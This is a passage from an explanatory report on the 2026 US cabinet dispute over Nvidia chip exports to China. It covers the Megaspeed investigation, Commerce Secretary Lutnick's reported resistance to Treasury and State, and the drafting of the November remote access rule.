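The evidence about the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is thinner. The NSC is reputed to have led that project too, but the heading and summary of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) name only BIS and Commerce. Chris McGuire, who later said that Commerce had been dragged into the November rule, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) about working on export control policy at the White House and the State Department. The testimony confirms that White House staff did this kind of work, but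 it doesn't establish who drafted the diffusion rule.

In January 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that the Trump and Biden administrations, "principally from the White House", had begun to exert more control over BIS. The committee approved and wanted Congress to go further. White House direction of export policy was therefore well established by November 2026, and Trump's personal decision on H200 sales had made it obvious.

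In 2026 BIS publicly credited others with writing its rule, which was new, or at least very rare. In 2022 and 2025 it had put its own name on rules that the White House wanted. Treasury's role is the larger change in substance. Treasury only reviewed what BIS wrote in 2022 and 2023, but if the press release is accurate, it wrote the 2026 rule itself.

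## How did the Megaspeed case split the cabinet?

Treasury's quarrel with Commerce was mainly about one company, Megaspeed. Treasury and several other departments wanted Commerce to put it on the Entity List, and for months Commerce didn't. Bessent has said so publicly. The more dramatic details come from unnamed officials who talked to reporters in the second week of November 2026, and nearly all of those quoted on the cabinet meetings took Bessent's side.

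### What investigators suspect

Megaspeed International uses Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to provide computing power to Chinese companies, according to ABC News. Before the November rule, that business was generally legal as long as the chips stayed where they were. US officials suspect Megaspeed also moved advanced chips into China, which would have required a license.

Curi and Caputo (2026), in the Axios article *Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair*, put Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia at "billions of dollars". The Information estimated that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatric shipped at least $7.5 billion in chips to China over two years, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*. The figures are compatible, since Megaspeed's purchases would include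 any servers it kept in Malaysia, but only The Information's estimate, which covers alleged smuggling, amounts to an accusation of lawbreaking. US officials have confirmed neither figure.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China, according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). The Taiwanese report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) says the company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Singapore's government has also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. As of December 1, 2026, Public Trust Tracker's sourced timeline of the case, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), listed no public charges or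 court filings.

The case became a political crisis because of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 30, 2025, according to the company. US intelligence officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. On November 8, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged an affair with her. Nvidia's board opened an investigation and expressed confidence in him, but he resigned four days later.

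The reported affair matters for chip policy mainly because Jensen Huang had been the leading advocate of selling Nvidia chips to China and had direct access to Trump. Officials had to consider whether a foreign intelligence service had a route to him. The board said it had no reason to believe that national security secrets had been compromised. The reports don't show that Alice Huang influenced Jensen Huang's lobbying or that he knew of any smuggling.

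### How the investigation left Commerce

Commerce and the Justice Department gave their version of the investigation in *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), released late on November 16, hours after Commerce released the remote access rule. They said that Commerce had noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

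Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, an inspection to find out whether a buyer is using controlled goods as it declared. They interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. These substantial steps show that Commerce did not ignore Megaspeed altogether.

The departments did not explain why the case changed hands, but The New York Times had offered an explanation a week earlier. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents were alarmed, according to the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Companies often talk to investigators about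 their cases, but they don't normally invoke the investigators' boss. Some officials thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken government procedure and might taint the evidence or the prosecution, so the government moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it.

A Commerce official gave the Times a more favorable account of Kessler's part. According to the summary in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case "strictly by the book". Justice then asked Commerce to pause its work.

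Other outlets have since made a stronger claim. Curi and Caputo (2026) wrote in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, the first of two Axios reports on November 11, that, according to the Times, Kessler had "abruptly stopped" the investigation. Slashdot's long excerpt and Stanciuc's summary don't support that, since both describe a sudden halt after Nvidia made contact but neither describes Kessler ordering it. He may have caused his investigators' case to end without telling anyone to stop.

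A separate Bloomberg account is more critical of Kessler. According to *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), Bloomberg reported that Teter phoned Kessler in late summer 2025 to find out whether BIS had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, and that after the call BIS staff had to send any requests for Nvidia through Kessler. If that is true, a political appointee took control of what investigators could ask a company that was lobbying his department. Telling staff to follow the rules would not answer that allegation. According to 黃, Commerce officials have also denied that the senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the investigation.

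In their statement, Commerce and Justice complained about "inaccurate information" in the press but did not identify any. The dates they gave are compatible with the Times's account, since "following" the June visit could easily mean several months later. They did not mention Teter's emails, Kessler, or the Entity List, which was the subject of Bessent's complaint. Commerce could have listed Megaspeed while prosecutors built a criminal case, because the two procedures are separate. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed may have made a listing seem less urgent, but the departments did not make this argument, and Nvidia's no-sell list does not bind other companies.

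Instead they defended their general record, citing 17 defendants charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling and an eighteen-fold increase in financial penalties over the Biden administration. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on December 3, cites current and former insiders who describe the opposite. According to the passages in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and frustrated Commerce investigators began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said.

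Both accounts could be accurate. Justice Department prosecutors file criminal charges, so the administration could still count a case among its successes even if Commerce's own agents took it to the FBI because their superiors were blocking it. The joint statement doesn't specify where each of the six investigations started.

### The memo of May 2026

When the case moved, White House and intelligence officials had been urging Lutnick and his advisers to act against Megaspeed since the fall of 2025, according to Curi and Caputo's unnamed sources. The same sources said that Kessler had heard repeated warnings in meetings of deputies, the officials just below cabinet rank. According to *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026), the Times revealed in October 2025 that US officials were looking at social contacts between Jensen and Alice Huang, and at whether Megaspeed was helping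 Chinese companies avoid export restrictions.

In spring 2026 Marco Rubio oversaw the drafting of a highly classified memo about the two Huangs. Rubio is secretary of state and, as national security adviser, also leads the National Security Council staff. The memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on the Megaspeed smuggling investigation, and it went to senior officials before Trump's trip to China on May 13–15. Curi and Caputo, citing multiple sources, report that Lutnick was one of the recipients. Commerce did not comment. The government hasn't released the memo, so its exact wording and its drafters' level of confidence aren't public.

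Rubio reportedly also warned Trump in person on Air Force One, shortly before a refueling stop in Alaska where Jensen Huang joined the delegation. Asked on November 9 whether he had known at the time, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then," according to Public Trust Tracker. But he also said that day that intelligence officials might have shown him the memo and that, if so, it hadn't made much of an impression on him, which is compatible with Rubio having warned him.

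On May 14, in the middle of the trip, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The timing doesn't show that Lutnick ignored the memo, although it looks bad for him. The sales were licensed under a policy Trump himself had announced, and some of the licenses were older than the memo. It is unclear how many chips the buyers received, because Beijing blocked some of the purchases.

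A meeting held after the memo is better evidence of a split. Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing", according to a single unnamed source in the second Axios report of November 11, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

Other companies besides Megaspeed were also at issue. In June, Reuters reported that Commerce was holding off on adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List, including DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. Administration officials also wanted the American cloud company Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet company. According to a Times report that Rogelberg summarizes, Kessler told them that Lutnick had concerns because canceling would halt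 a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly said he didn't understand the rush. The Oracle deal was a clear case of remote access, which the November rule restricts, and the dispute over it suggests that the same people were divided over rented chips before the rule came out.

### Three approvals from Trump

Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion at least three times: in May, in August and on November 5. They base their article on six "high-level sources", some of whom heard the discussions while others had only been briefed on them.

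Caputo and Curi don't describe what Trump agreed to in May or August. It could have been an Entity List entry for Megaspeed, a wider set of restrictions, or a general instruction to act. The August agreement may be related to a remote access rule, because The Information reported that month that a small group had been working on one. But Caputo and Curi don't make that connection, and the group could have started for other reasons.

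The sources blame Lutnick for the lack of results. One official said that Lutnick was "stalling it out" and had previously met Trump alone to change his mind about the export limits. If Lutnick succeeded, he was following the president's latest wishes, however much that annoyed his colleagues. He would have been defying Trump only if Trump still wanted the restrictions after they talked, and the sources don't establish that for May or August.

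### The meetings of November 5

On Thursday, November 5, two days after the midterm elections, Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room. News of Jensen Huang's relationship was already causing trouble for the administration. The day before, three Republican House committee chairs had asked Huang to brief them privately.

The two Axios reports describe the meeting differently. In the first, Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List, and Lutnick stammered before replying, "I don't know. I'll look into it." In the second, the group sided with Bessent, and Lutnick seemed to agree but then muttered, "I need to check with the president."

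He may have said both. The first remark answers a question and the second reacts to the group's conclusion, so they could come from different points in the same meeting. But promising to look into the matter sounds like pleading ignorance, while wanting to check with the president sounds like keeping his options open. The same two reporters published both reports on the same day, but only the second mentions the visit to the Oval Office, which takes up much of it. The reporters evidently learned more in between. Because the two reports may share sources, the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

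According to the second report, someone in the room answered Lutnick, "Great. Why don't we do it today?" Around 5 p.m. the group went to see Trump, who called Elon Musk, whom Axios described as a tech adviser. Musk supported the restrictions, as did Bessent, Rubio, Hegseth and Greer. Only Lutnick objected. He warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump said, "Let's get it done."

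Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back". The others told him that the president had made a decision and that his job was to carry it out. Six days later, when Axios published the story, one source complained that nothing had happened.

Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce spokesperson, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations, including those about the Oval Office meeting and the three approvals. Her denial contradicts the first report's central claim, but she may only have been disputing whether Bessent's questioning amounted to a confrontation. None of the six sources is quoted defending Lutnick, so the account of how he sounded and what he intended comes from people who wanted him to give way. The reported quotations are best treated as recollections of what people said. The claim that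 Lutnick stood alone against four cabinet colleagues is more credible, because Bessent soon confirmed much of it.

### "Commerce has the pen"

On November 13, the day after Jensen Huang resigned, Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, the Defense Department, the trade representative's office and the State Department had favored listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen". He said anyone who wanted to know more would have to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

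Bessent had now publicly blamed a fellow cabinet secretary's department. He would not discuss the Situation Room meeting, telling CNBC that officials "don't repeat conversations" from there. Lotz (2026) notes in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* that he also did not deny the reports of tension. Axios, Fortune and the Associated Press asked Commerce for a response but had not received one when they published.

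The departments Bessent named may not have had enough votes to approve the listing. The trade representative's office has no seat on the committee that votes on Entity List additions, and Treasury takes part only "where appropriate". If Treasury had no vote and Commerce was opposed, State and Defense would also have needed the Energy Department to make a majority, and Bessent didn't mention Energy. He also didn't say whether any department had formally proposed the listing, so his account doesn't show whether Commerce was holding up a proposal or merely declining to make one.

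Another of Bessent's remarks doesn't fit the administration's policy. According to the Associated Press, he said he was frustrated because Trump had made it very clear that China should not get Nvidia chips "above H100s". But almost a year earlier, Trump had approved the sale to China of the H200, the H100's successor, which has more memory. Bessent probably misspoke, and meant that China should not get chips more advanced than the H200.

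Trump partly supported Bessent's version on November 16, when he said that Lutnick "might have delayed it", though he also said he understood both sides. That leaves each official's position resting on evidence of very different quality:

| Official | Reported position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | List Megaspeed | His own statement on CNBC |
| Marco Rubio, State and national security adviser | List Megaspeed | Bessent on the State Department's view; unnamed sources on the meetings |
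| Pete Hegseth, Defense | List Megaspeed | Bessent on the department's view; unnamed sources on the meetings |
| Jamieson Greer, trade representative | List Megaspeed | Bessent on the office's view; unnamed sources on the meetings |
| Elon Musk, adviser | Impose the restrictions | Unnamed sources only |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Delay or avoid restrictions | Unnamed sources; Trump's remark that he "might have delayed it" |
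| Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce | Resist restrictions | Unnamed sources only |

Three days after Bessent's interview, Commerce issued a press release attributing its new remote access rule to the organizations of Bessent and Rubio, who had reportedly prevailed over the commerce secretary in front of the president during the dispute.

But the rule did not give them what they had asked for. It restricts Megaspeed's kind of business but doesn't name the company, which was still not on the Entity List as of November 17. By November 20, Democrats in Congress were investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce had affected the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

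## What did each side argue about selling chips to China?

The cabinet was divided over newer Nvidia chips, which Chinese companies could not buy but could rent in other countries or, investigators suspect, smuggle home. Lutnick expected much more harm from stopping this than his colleagues did. The cabinet accepted selling China some older chips. Trump had approved sales of the H200, Lutnick's department licensed them, and Bessent said on November 20 that sales of older chips needed no further limits.

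### The case for restraint

Lutnick's best-known argument is his November 5 warning that new restrictions would start a trade war. According to Caputo and Curi, Jensen Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips is good for national security, because it keeps China dependent on the United States and discourages it from developing alternatives. Lutnick made this case himself on CNBC in July 2025, when the administration was letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip than the H200. He said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

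Developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own software tools, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. As long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei and other Chinese chip designers have fewer customers and less money for research. Jeffrey Kessler made a milder version of this argument in January 2026, when he said in the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement of the H200 policy that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

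Taken literally, this argument supports selling China second-rate chips, but the disputes over Megaspeed and Oracle were about chips that China was not allowed to buy. Lutnick could reply that renting out chips is an even better way to create dependence, since the chips stay outside China and their owner can switch them off. In the Oracle case, however, the objections attributed to Lutnick were about a lost shipment and an unnecessary rush.

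### The case for tighter controls

Bessent has said more in public about who caused the delay than about why the restrictions matter, so the arguments for them come mostly from others. Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, told Lutnick in a July 2025 letter that training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and that every big cluster a Chinese company rents or smuggles narrows the American lead, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. When the controls began in 2022, security officials feared that the chips could help Beijing crack American encryption and design weapons, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Loophole Puts Howard Lutnick and Cantor Ties under Scrutiny* (2026), which cites a New York Times investigation.

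Another argument is that if Nvidia's factories can't make enough chips for everyone, sending a chip to a data center that serves Tencent makes an American developer wait for one. The White House relied on this argument when it said the November rule would steer chips to American companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already accepted that selling chips to China could reduce American supply. Its January rule required anyone exporting H200s to China to certify that the United States had enough of them and that making them for China would not divert factory capacity. Before November, nobody had to certify this for the newer, scarcer chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia.

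### Would Beijing retaliate?

Recent events give Lutnick's warning some support. In December 2024, a day after BIS added about 140 companies to the Entity List, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earth minerals, though it had other grievances too, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Trump and Xi settled the dispute with the October 2025 truce, in which each government suspended its new restrictions for a year. The American suspension was originally due to end in November 2026, which made the timing of the cabinet's argument about Megaspeed sensitive.

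But both episodes followed measures against large numbers of Chinese companies, and Megaspeed is a single company based in Singapore. A rule about rented chips is broader, but it takes away nothing that China physically possesses. Lutnick's warning is more convincing as a reason not to blacklist a hundred Chinese firms at once than as a reason to leave Megaspeed alone. Bessent and Greer, who had conducted the trade talks with China since 2025, knew what Beijing might do and had as much to lose from a collapse as anyone, yet both favored acting.

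Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Waldvogel and colleagues that he doubted Beijing would react much to the November rule. He said Chinese leaders want to keep pace with American AI companies, but the part of the government he considers more influential wants to build up domestic chipmaking and eventually stop using Nvidia's chips. Officials who want that have little reason to fight for the right to rent American chips.

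Chan's view weakens Lutnick's first argument but in one way supports his second. If Beijing's planners want Chinese companies to stop using Nvidia chips, an American ban on renting the chips helps them achieve that.

### Does buying American chips keep China dependent?

The dependence argument works only if China cooperates, and for the most part it hasn't. China created the third phase of its national chip investment fund in 2024, with about $47 billion. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had ordered state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Trump offered China the H200 the next month, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, soon said that China was "rejecting" it (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing later blocked some purchases that Commerce had licensed.

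A defender of the sales could say that Beijing resists them because it knows that cheap access to Nvidia chips hurts Huawei. Otherwise, it would have no need to stop anyone from buying. That is a fair point about what Chinese officials believe, but whether they are right depends on what limits Chinese chipmakers. If the chipmakers lack customers, American chips slow them down by taking business away. But if they lack factory capacity, they sell everything they can make anyway, and American chips add to China's total.

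The available figures support the second answer. In June 2025 Kessler himself told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. That would be a large increase, but still a small number for a country with several companies building frontier models. Export controls on chipmaking equipment are one reason for the shortage, and selling finished chips to China does not affect it.

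The software argument may matter more in the longer run. A developer who has spent five years using Nvidia's tools will be harder for Huawei to win over, even once Huawei has surplus chips. But this benefit is slow and uncertain, while a Chinese company can use rented chips to train a model immediately.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing in Southeast Asia, according to the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. The largest deal on record, Oracle's lease of about 100,000 advanced chips to Tencent, divided the Commerce Department from the rest of the administration.

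Huawei's leading chip has about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's B200. If Oracle's chips were B200s, the lease would have given a single Chinese company more computing power than Huawei's entire estimated output for 2025. The comparison is rough, but it supports the officials who thought rented chips were too important to leave unregulated.

### The H200 decision

Lutnick said in November 2025 that Trump would personally decide whether Nvidia could sell the H200 to China after hearing from "lots of different advisers", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Two weeks later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, with the US government taking a 25% cut.

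JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, calls the 25% a fee, while Caputo and Curi call it a tariff. The label matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration could get around this by charging a tariff on imports instead, because the January rule requires independent testing in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country before they go to China.

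The other conditions were strict on paper. The policy covers only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, which includes the H200 (about 15,800) but not the B200 (around 36,000). Chinese buyers need procedures for screening their customers. Sellers must also provide safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. So BIS was already worried in January about who might use an H200 over a network, ten months before it restricted renting better chips in other countries.

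Trump made the decision, and nobody has reported that Bessent opposed it, so Lutnick was apparently not alone in favoring Nvidia. The decision also shows that Trump had accepted the case for selling older chips, which gave Lutnick some grounds to think Trump might apply the same reasoning more widely.

### The guidance of May 31

Six months later, the administration argued over whether it had allowed far more than intended. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now get the most advanced chips without restriction. BIS published its guidance two days later, on a Sunday.

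The problem arose from the AI Diffusion Rule, which Tech Times says moved a license requirement for certain chips from one section of the regulations to another. When the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. Some Chinese companies bought chips from American suppliers or regional distributors through subsidiaries they had set up in places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

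BIS replied that nothing had lapsed. The requirement to look at a buyer's ultimate parent had applied since November 2023, and the bureau said it had enforced that requirement continuously. Some officials privately disagreed and thought BIS's own policy had left a gap, according to Bloomberg reporting that Tech Times cites. Tech Times puts the gap at 18 months, but the non-enforcement announcement was only about a year old.

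BIS probably has the better legal argument, because a promise not to enforce one rule doesn't repeal another. But its critics have the better practical argument, because the bureau could have removed the doubt at any time with a short notice. It issued one within two days once the White House and Congress were alarmed. The department may have delayed because it was reluctant to restrict sales, or because it hadn't noticed the confusion.

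### DeepSeek and the Entity List

The next dispute was over companies in China itself. Rogelberg describes the June 2026 delay in adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List as Lutnick's decision. But Commerce had not added any company to the list since October 2025, according to CBS reporting cited in the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*.

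The freeze began in October 2025, the month of Trump's truce with Xi, and lasted more than a year. It looks like a consequence of the truce, and Trump could have ended it at any time. Lutnick may have enthusiastically supported the freeze, and his department could easily maintain it because it controlled the committee's calendar. Still, the long halt is better evidence of Trump's priorities than of Lutnick's disobedience.

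Listing DeepSeek would also have changed less than the publicity suggested. Because DeepSeek is headquartered in China, it already needed a license for advanced chips. A listing would have extended that requirement to many ordinary American products, but it would not have stopped the company from renting computing power abroad.

### Oracle's lease to Tencent

The Oracle lease was to last five years and would have put the chips in Oracle's own data centers across Southeast Asia, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*. Tencent was to pay roughly 30% in advance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). The lease was worth about as much as Tencent's total capital spending in the second quarter of 2026. These terms come from press reports, and neither company had confirmed the deal when Holloway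 (2026) examined it in *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease* on October 1.

Because the lease was legal, officials who wanted to stop it had to persuade Oracle to cancel. Kessler reportedly objected, but that did not stop them. On November 4, the day before the Situation Room meeting, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled the lease under pressure from the administration (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*).

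The dependence argument is about weaker chips, so it is hard to defend this case with it. Kessler's reported objection about the lost shipment sounds more like concern for Nvidia's sales. The case also doesn't fit well with the claim that tighter controls always favor American companies, since the landlord losing $7 billion was American. The November rule settled the matter for future deals. Even if the chips had been H200s, the lease would have been about 130 times the licensing threshold.

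### Two versions of the remote access rule

The same disagreement ran through the drafting of the November rule. On November 15, the day before BIS released it, The New York Times was still describing rules that Lutnick was drafting. Commerce had been pushing for a narrower version than other officials wanted, according to people familiar with the discussions. China Money Network gives enough detail to compare Commerce's proposal with what BIS published:

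| Issue | Commerce's proposal | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Norway | Any country, if the data center serves Chinese companies; extra controls on the first five |
| Data centers already in operation | Exempt | License needed to continue after 90 days |
| Chinese customers who train AI models | Operator notifies the government | License needed above the threshold |
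| Threshold | Higher than others wanted | 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s |

Commerce lost on all four points. Chris McGuire objected that the narrower version would let Chinese companies rent from data centers in countries outside the list. The published rule addresses his objection by applying to customers wherever they rent. Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

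This comparison makes the press release more credible. Commerce had argued for notification and a short list of countries, so it probably would not have chosen to write a worldwide license requirement. But five of Commerce's seven countries appear in the rule's separate provision on diversion. Treasury and the National Security Council may have built on Commerce's draft instead of replacing it, or all three may have worked from a common list.

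### The rivalry between Bessent and Lutnick

Bessent and Lutnick were competitors before the administration began. As co-chair of the 2024 transition, Lutnick was helping to choose Trump's senior officials when he decided he wanted to be treasury secretary himself. He and Bessent lobbied for the job for about two weeks, through allies and in meetings at Mar-a-Lago, according to Waldvogel and colleagues. Trump chose Bessent just before Thanksgiving, and the two men have since competed to be the administration's dominant economic official.

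That history helps explain why Bessent was willing to blame Lutnick's department on television, but it doesn't explain the dispute over chip sales. Rubio, Hegseth and Greer, who had neither won nor lost the Treasury job, reportedly took Bessent's side. Lutnick had also been defending chip sales in public since at least July 2025, before the worst of the quarrel.

### Lutnick's business ties and friendship with Huang

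Critics have suggested that Lutnick had a financial motive. He ran the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald for decades, and his sons run it now. In a November 17 letter to the firm, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) and colleagues from the Foreign Affairs Committee asked whether he had endangered national security to make money for his children. They suggested that by keeping Megaspeed off the Entity List, he had held up Nvidia's share price while Cantor sold Nvidia shares.

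The letter's financial evidence is weak. It values Cantor's early 2025 holding of more than 3.5 million shares at over $1.3 billion, or about $370 a share, when Nvidia was trading at well under half that price. More importantly, Cantor said on November 18 that it held the stock because of transactions with clients (Moore, *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia’s CEO a Direct Line to Trump*, 2026). Cantor attributes the fall in its holdings to clients closing swaps (The Dispute Index, *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia*, 2026). In such a swap, the client takes the gains and losses on a share without owning it, and the firm buys the share to cover itself. If Cantor's account is right, its clients, not Cantor, would have lost money if Nvidia's price had fallen.

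A more serious concern is that Lutnick argued for terms that would have been easier on a client of Cantor, his sons' firm. The client, the Singaporean company Bitdeer, plans to open a data center called A201 in southern Malaysia in 2027. The data center will probably serve Tencent, according to a person with knowledge of the arrangement. Commerce's proposal would have required A201 to notify the government if Tencent trained AI models there, while the published rule requires a license for its chips. Cantor acted as a sales agent for a Bitdeer share offering of up to $1 billion in 2026, and it has an indirect stake in Bitdeer through the cryptocurrency firm Tether.

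The Times found no evidence, however, that this shared interest influenced Lutnick, and these clients are a small part of Cantor's business. A Commerce spokesperson said that Lutnick had complied with his ethics agreements and that he and his sons do not discuss department matters or Cantor's business with each other.

The dates also complicate the accusation. Senator Warren and Representative Dean, both Democrats, pointed out in a December 2025 letter that Lutnick had not finished transferring his stake in Cantor until October 6 of that year. Before that, a White House waiver let him take part in certain decisions that could affect the firm. He no longer owned any of it by the time of the 2026 disputes. The criminal conflict-of-interest law covers the finances of an official's spouse and minor children but not those of adult sons, so only a general ethics rule against using public office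 to benefit relatives would apply.

Lutnick's friendship with Huang is easier to document. Lutnick said on a podcast in January that he had promised Huang "really easy access to the president". Huang lobbied the president for looser export rules. Lutnick and Huang met again in July 2026, while the government was investigating Megaspeed and two months after Lutnick reportedly received the classified memo about Huang. If Lutnick had read the memo, the meeting was a serious lapse of judgment. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes critics who ask whether the friendship and Lutnick's ties to Chinese companies led to weak oversight.

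Lutnick's friendship with Huang is hard to separate from the policy, because Huang persuaded him to support it. The evidence best supports a real disagreement in which Lutnick gave more weight to Nvidia's sales and the truce with China, a view Trump had often shared. Huang's access probably strengthened that view, and the rivalry with Bessent made the argument public. The claim that Lutnick acted to enrich his family remains unproven. On December 2, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked Commerce's inspector general to investigate the administration's conflicts of interest over Nvidia (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026). An inspector general can examine the department's own emails, which would test the claim better than Cantor's share filings.

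## What did Trump say after the rule, and does it conflict with the rule?

Trump didn't defend the chip rule in any of his widely reported remarks between November 16 and 19. He called the cabinet's quarrel a reasonable difference of opinion, promised a decision without saying what it would be about, and then told a summit in China that the United States opposed regulation that would "stifle" AI. The summit remark mostly doesn't conflict with the rule, because Trump was talking about limits on AI itself, not about who may buy or rent American chips. His November 16 comments, which did concern chips, are harder to reconcile with the rule.

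### "Two different views"

On the morning of Monday, November 16, Trump spoke to reporters at the White House as he left for Asia. He said there were "two different views" about restricting chips. One was "you don't want to insult China", and the other was "go, you know, down and dirty and do what you have to do". He would not call either view right or wrong, Waldvogel and colleagues report. "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," he said, a concern similar to Lutnick's warning about a trade war. He also said, "I'll make a decision."

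That promise was odd because Trump had reportedly approved restrictions eleven days earlier and, according to the Post, the White House had ordered Commerce to act only hours before he spoke.

Trump may have meant a different decision, such as whether to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, where it still did not appear. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News presents the "blow-up" remark as Trump's explanation of why Lutnick might have held back. If so, Trump was describing Lutnick's worry, not his own plans. Or he may have thought the rule could still change, since the Federal Register didn't publish it until Thursday and Commerce could have withdrawn it quickly if he had asked. He may also not have known that Commerce had released it. The Megaspeed explanation has the most support because that decision was still open, but Trump spoke broadly enough to cover any chip restrictions.

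Bessent had given a different impression of Trump's views. On November 13 he said Trump had "made it very clear" which chips China should not receive, according to Catalini and Rugaber. Three days later Trump said he understood both sides "very well". The two also publicly disagreed about who should lead Nvidia next. Bessent told Fox Business the next leader should come from outside the company, while Trump said bringing back Jensen Huang "certainly isn't a bad idea".

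On Tuesday, November 17, a reporter asked Trump whether the disagreement had come up on the flight to Asia. "It's two opinions. It's two lines of thought," he said, adding that "they've handled it very well". The Post article says he played down the tension, while *Donald Trump reconoce divisiones internas en su Gobierno*, in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, says he acknowledged internal divisions. Both descriptions are fair, since he admitted the split but denied that it was a problem.

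### The talks with Xi

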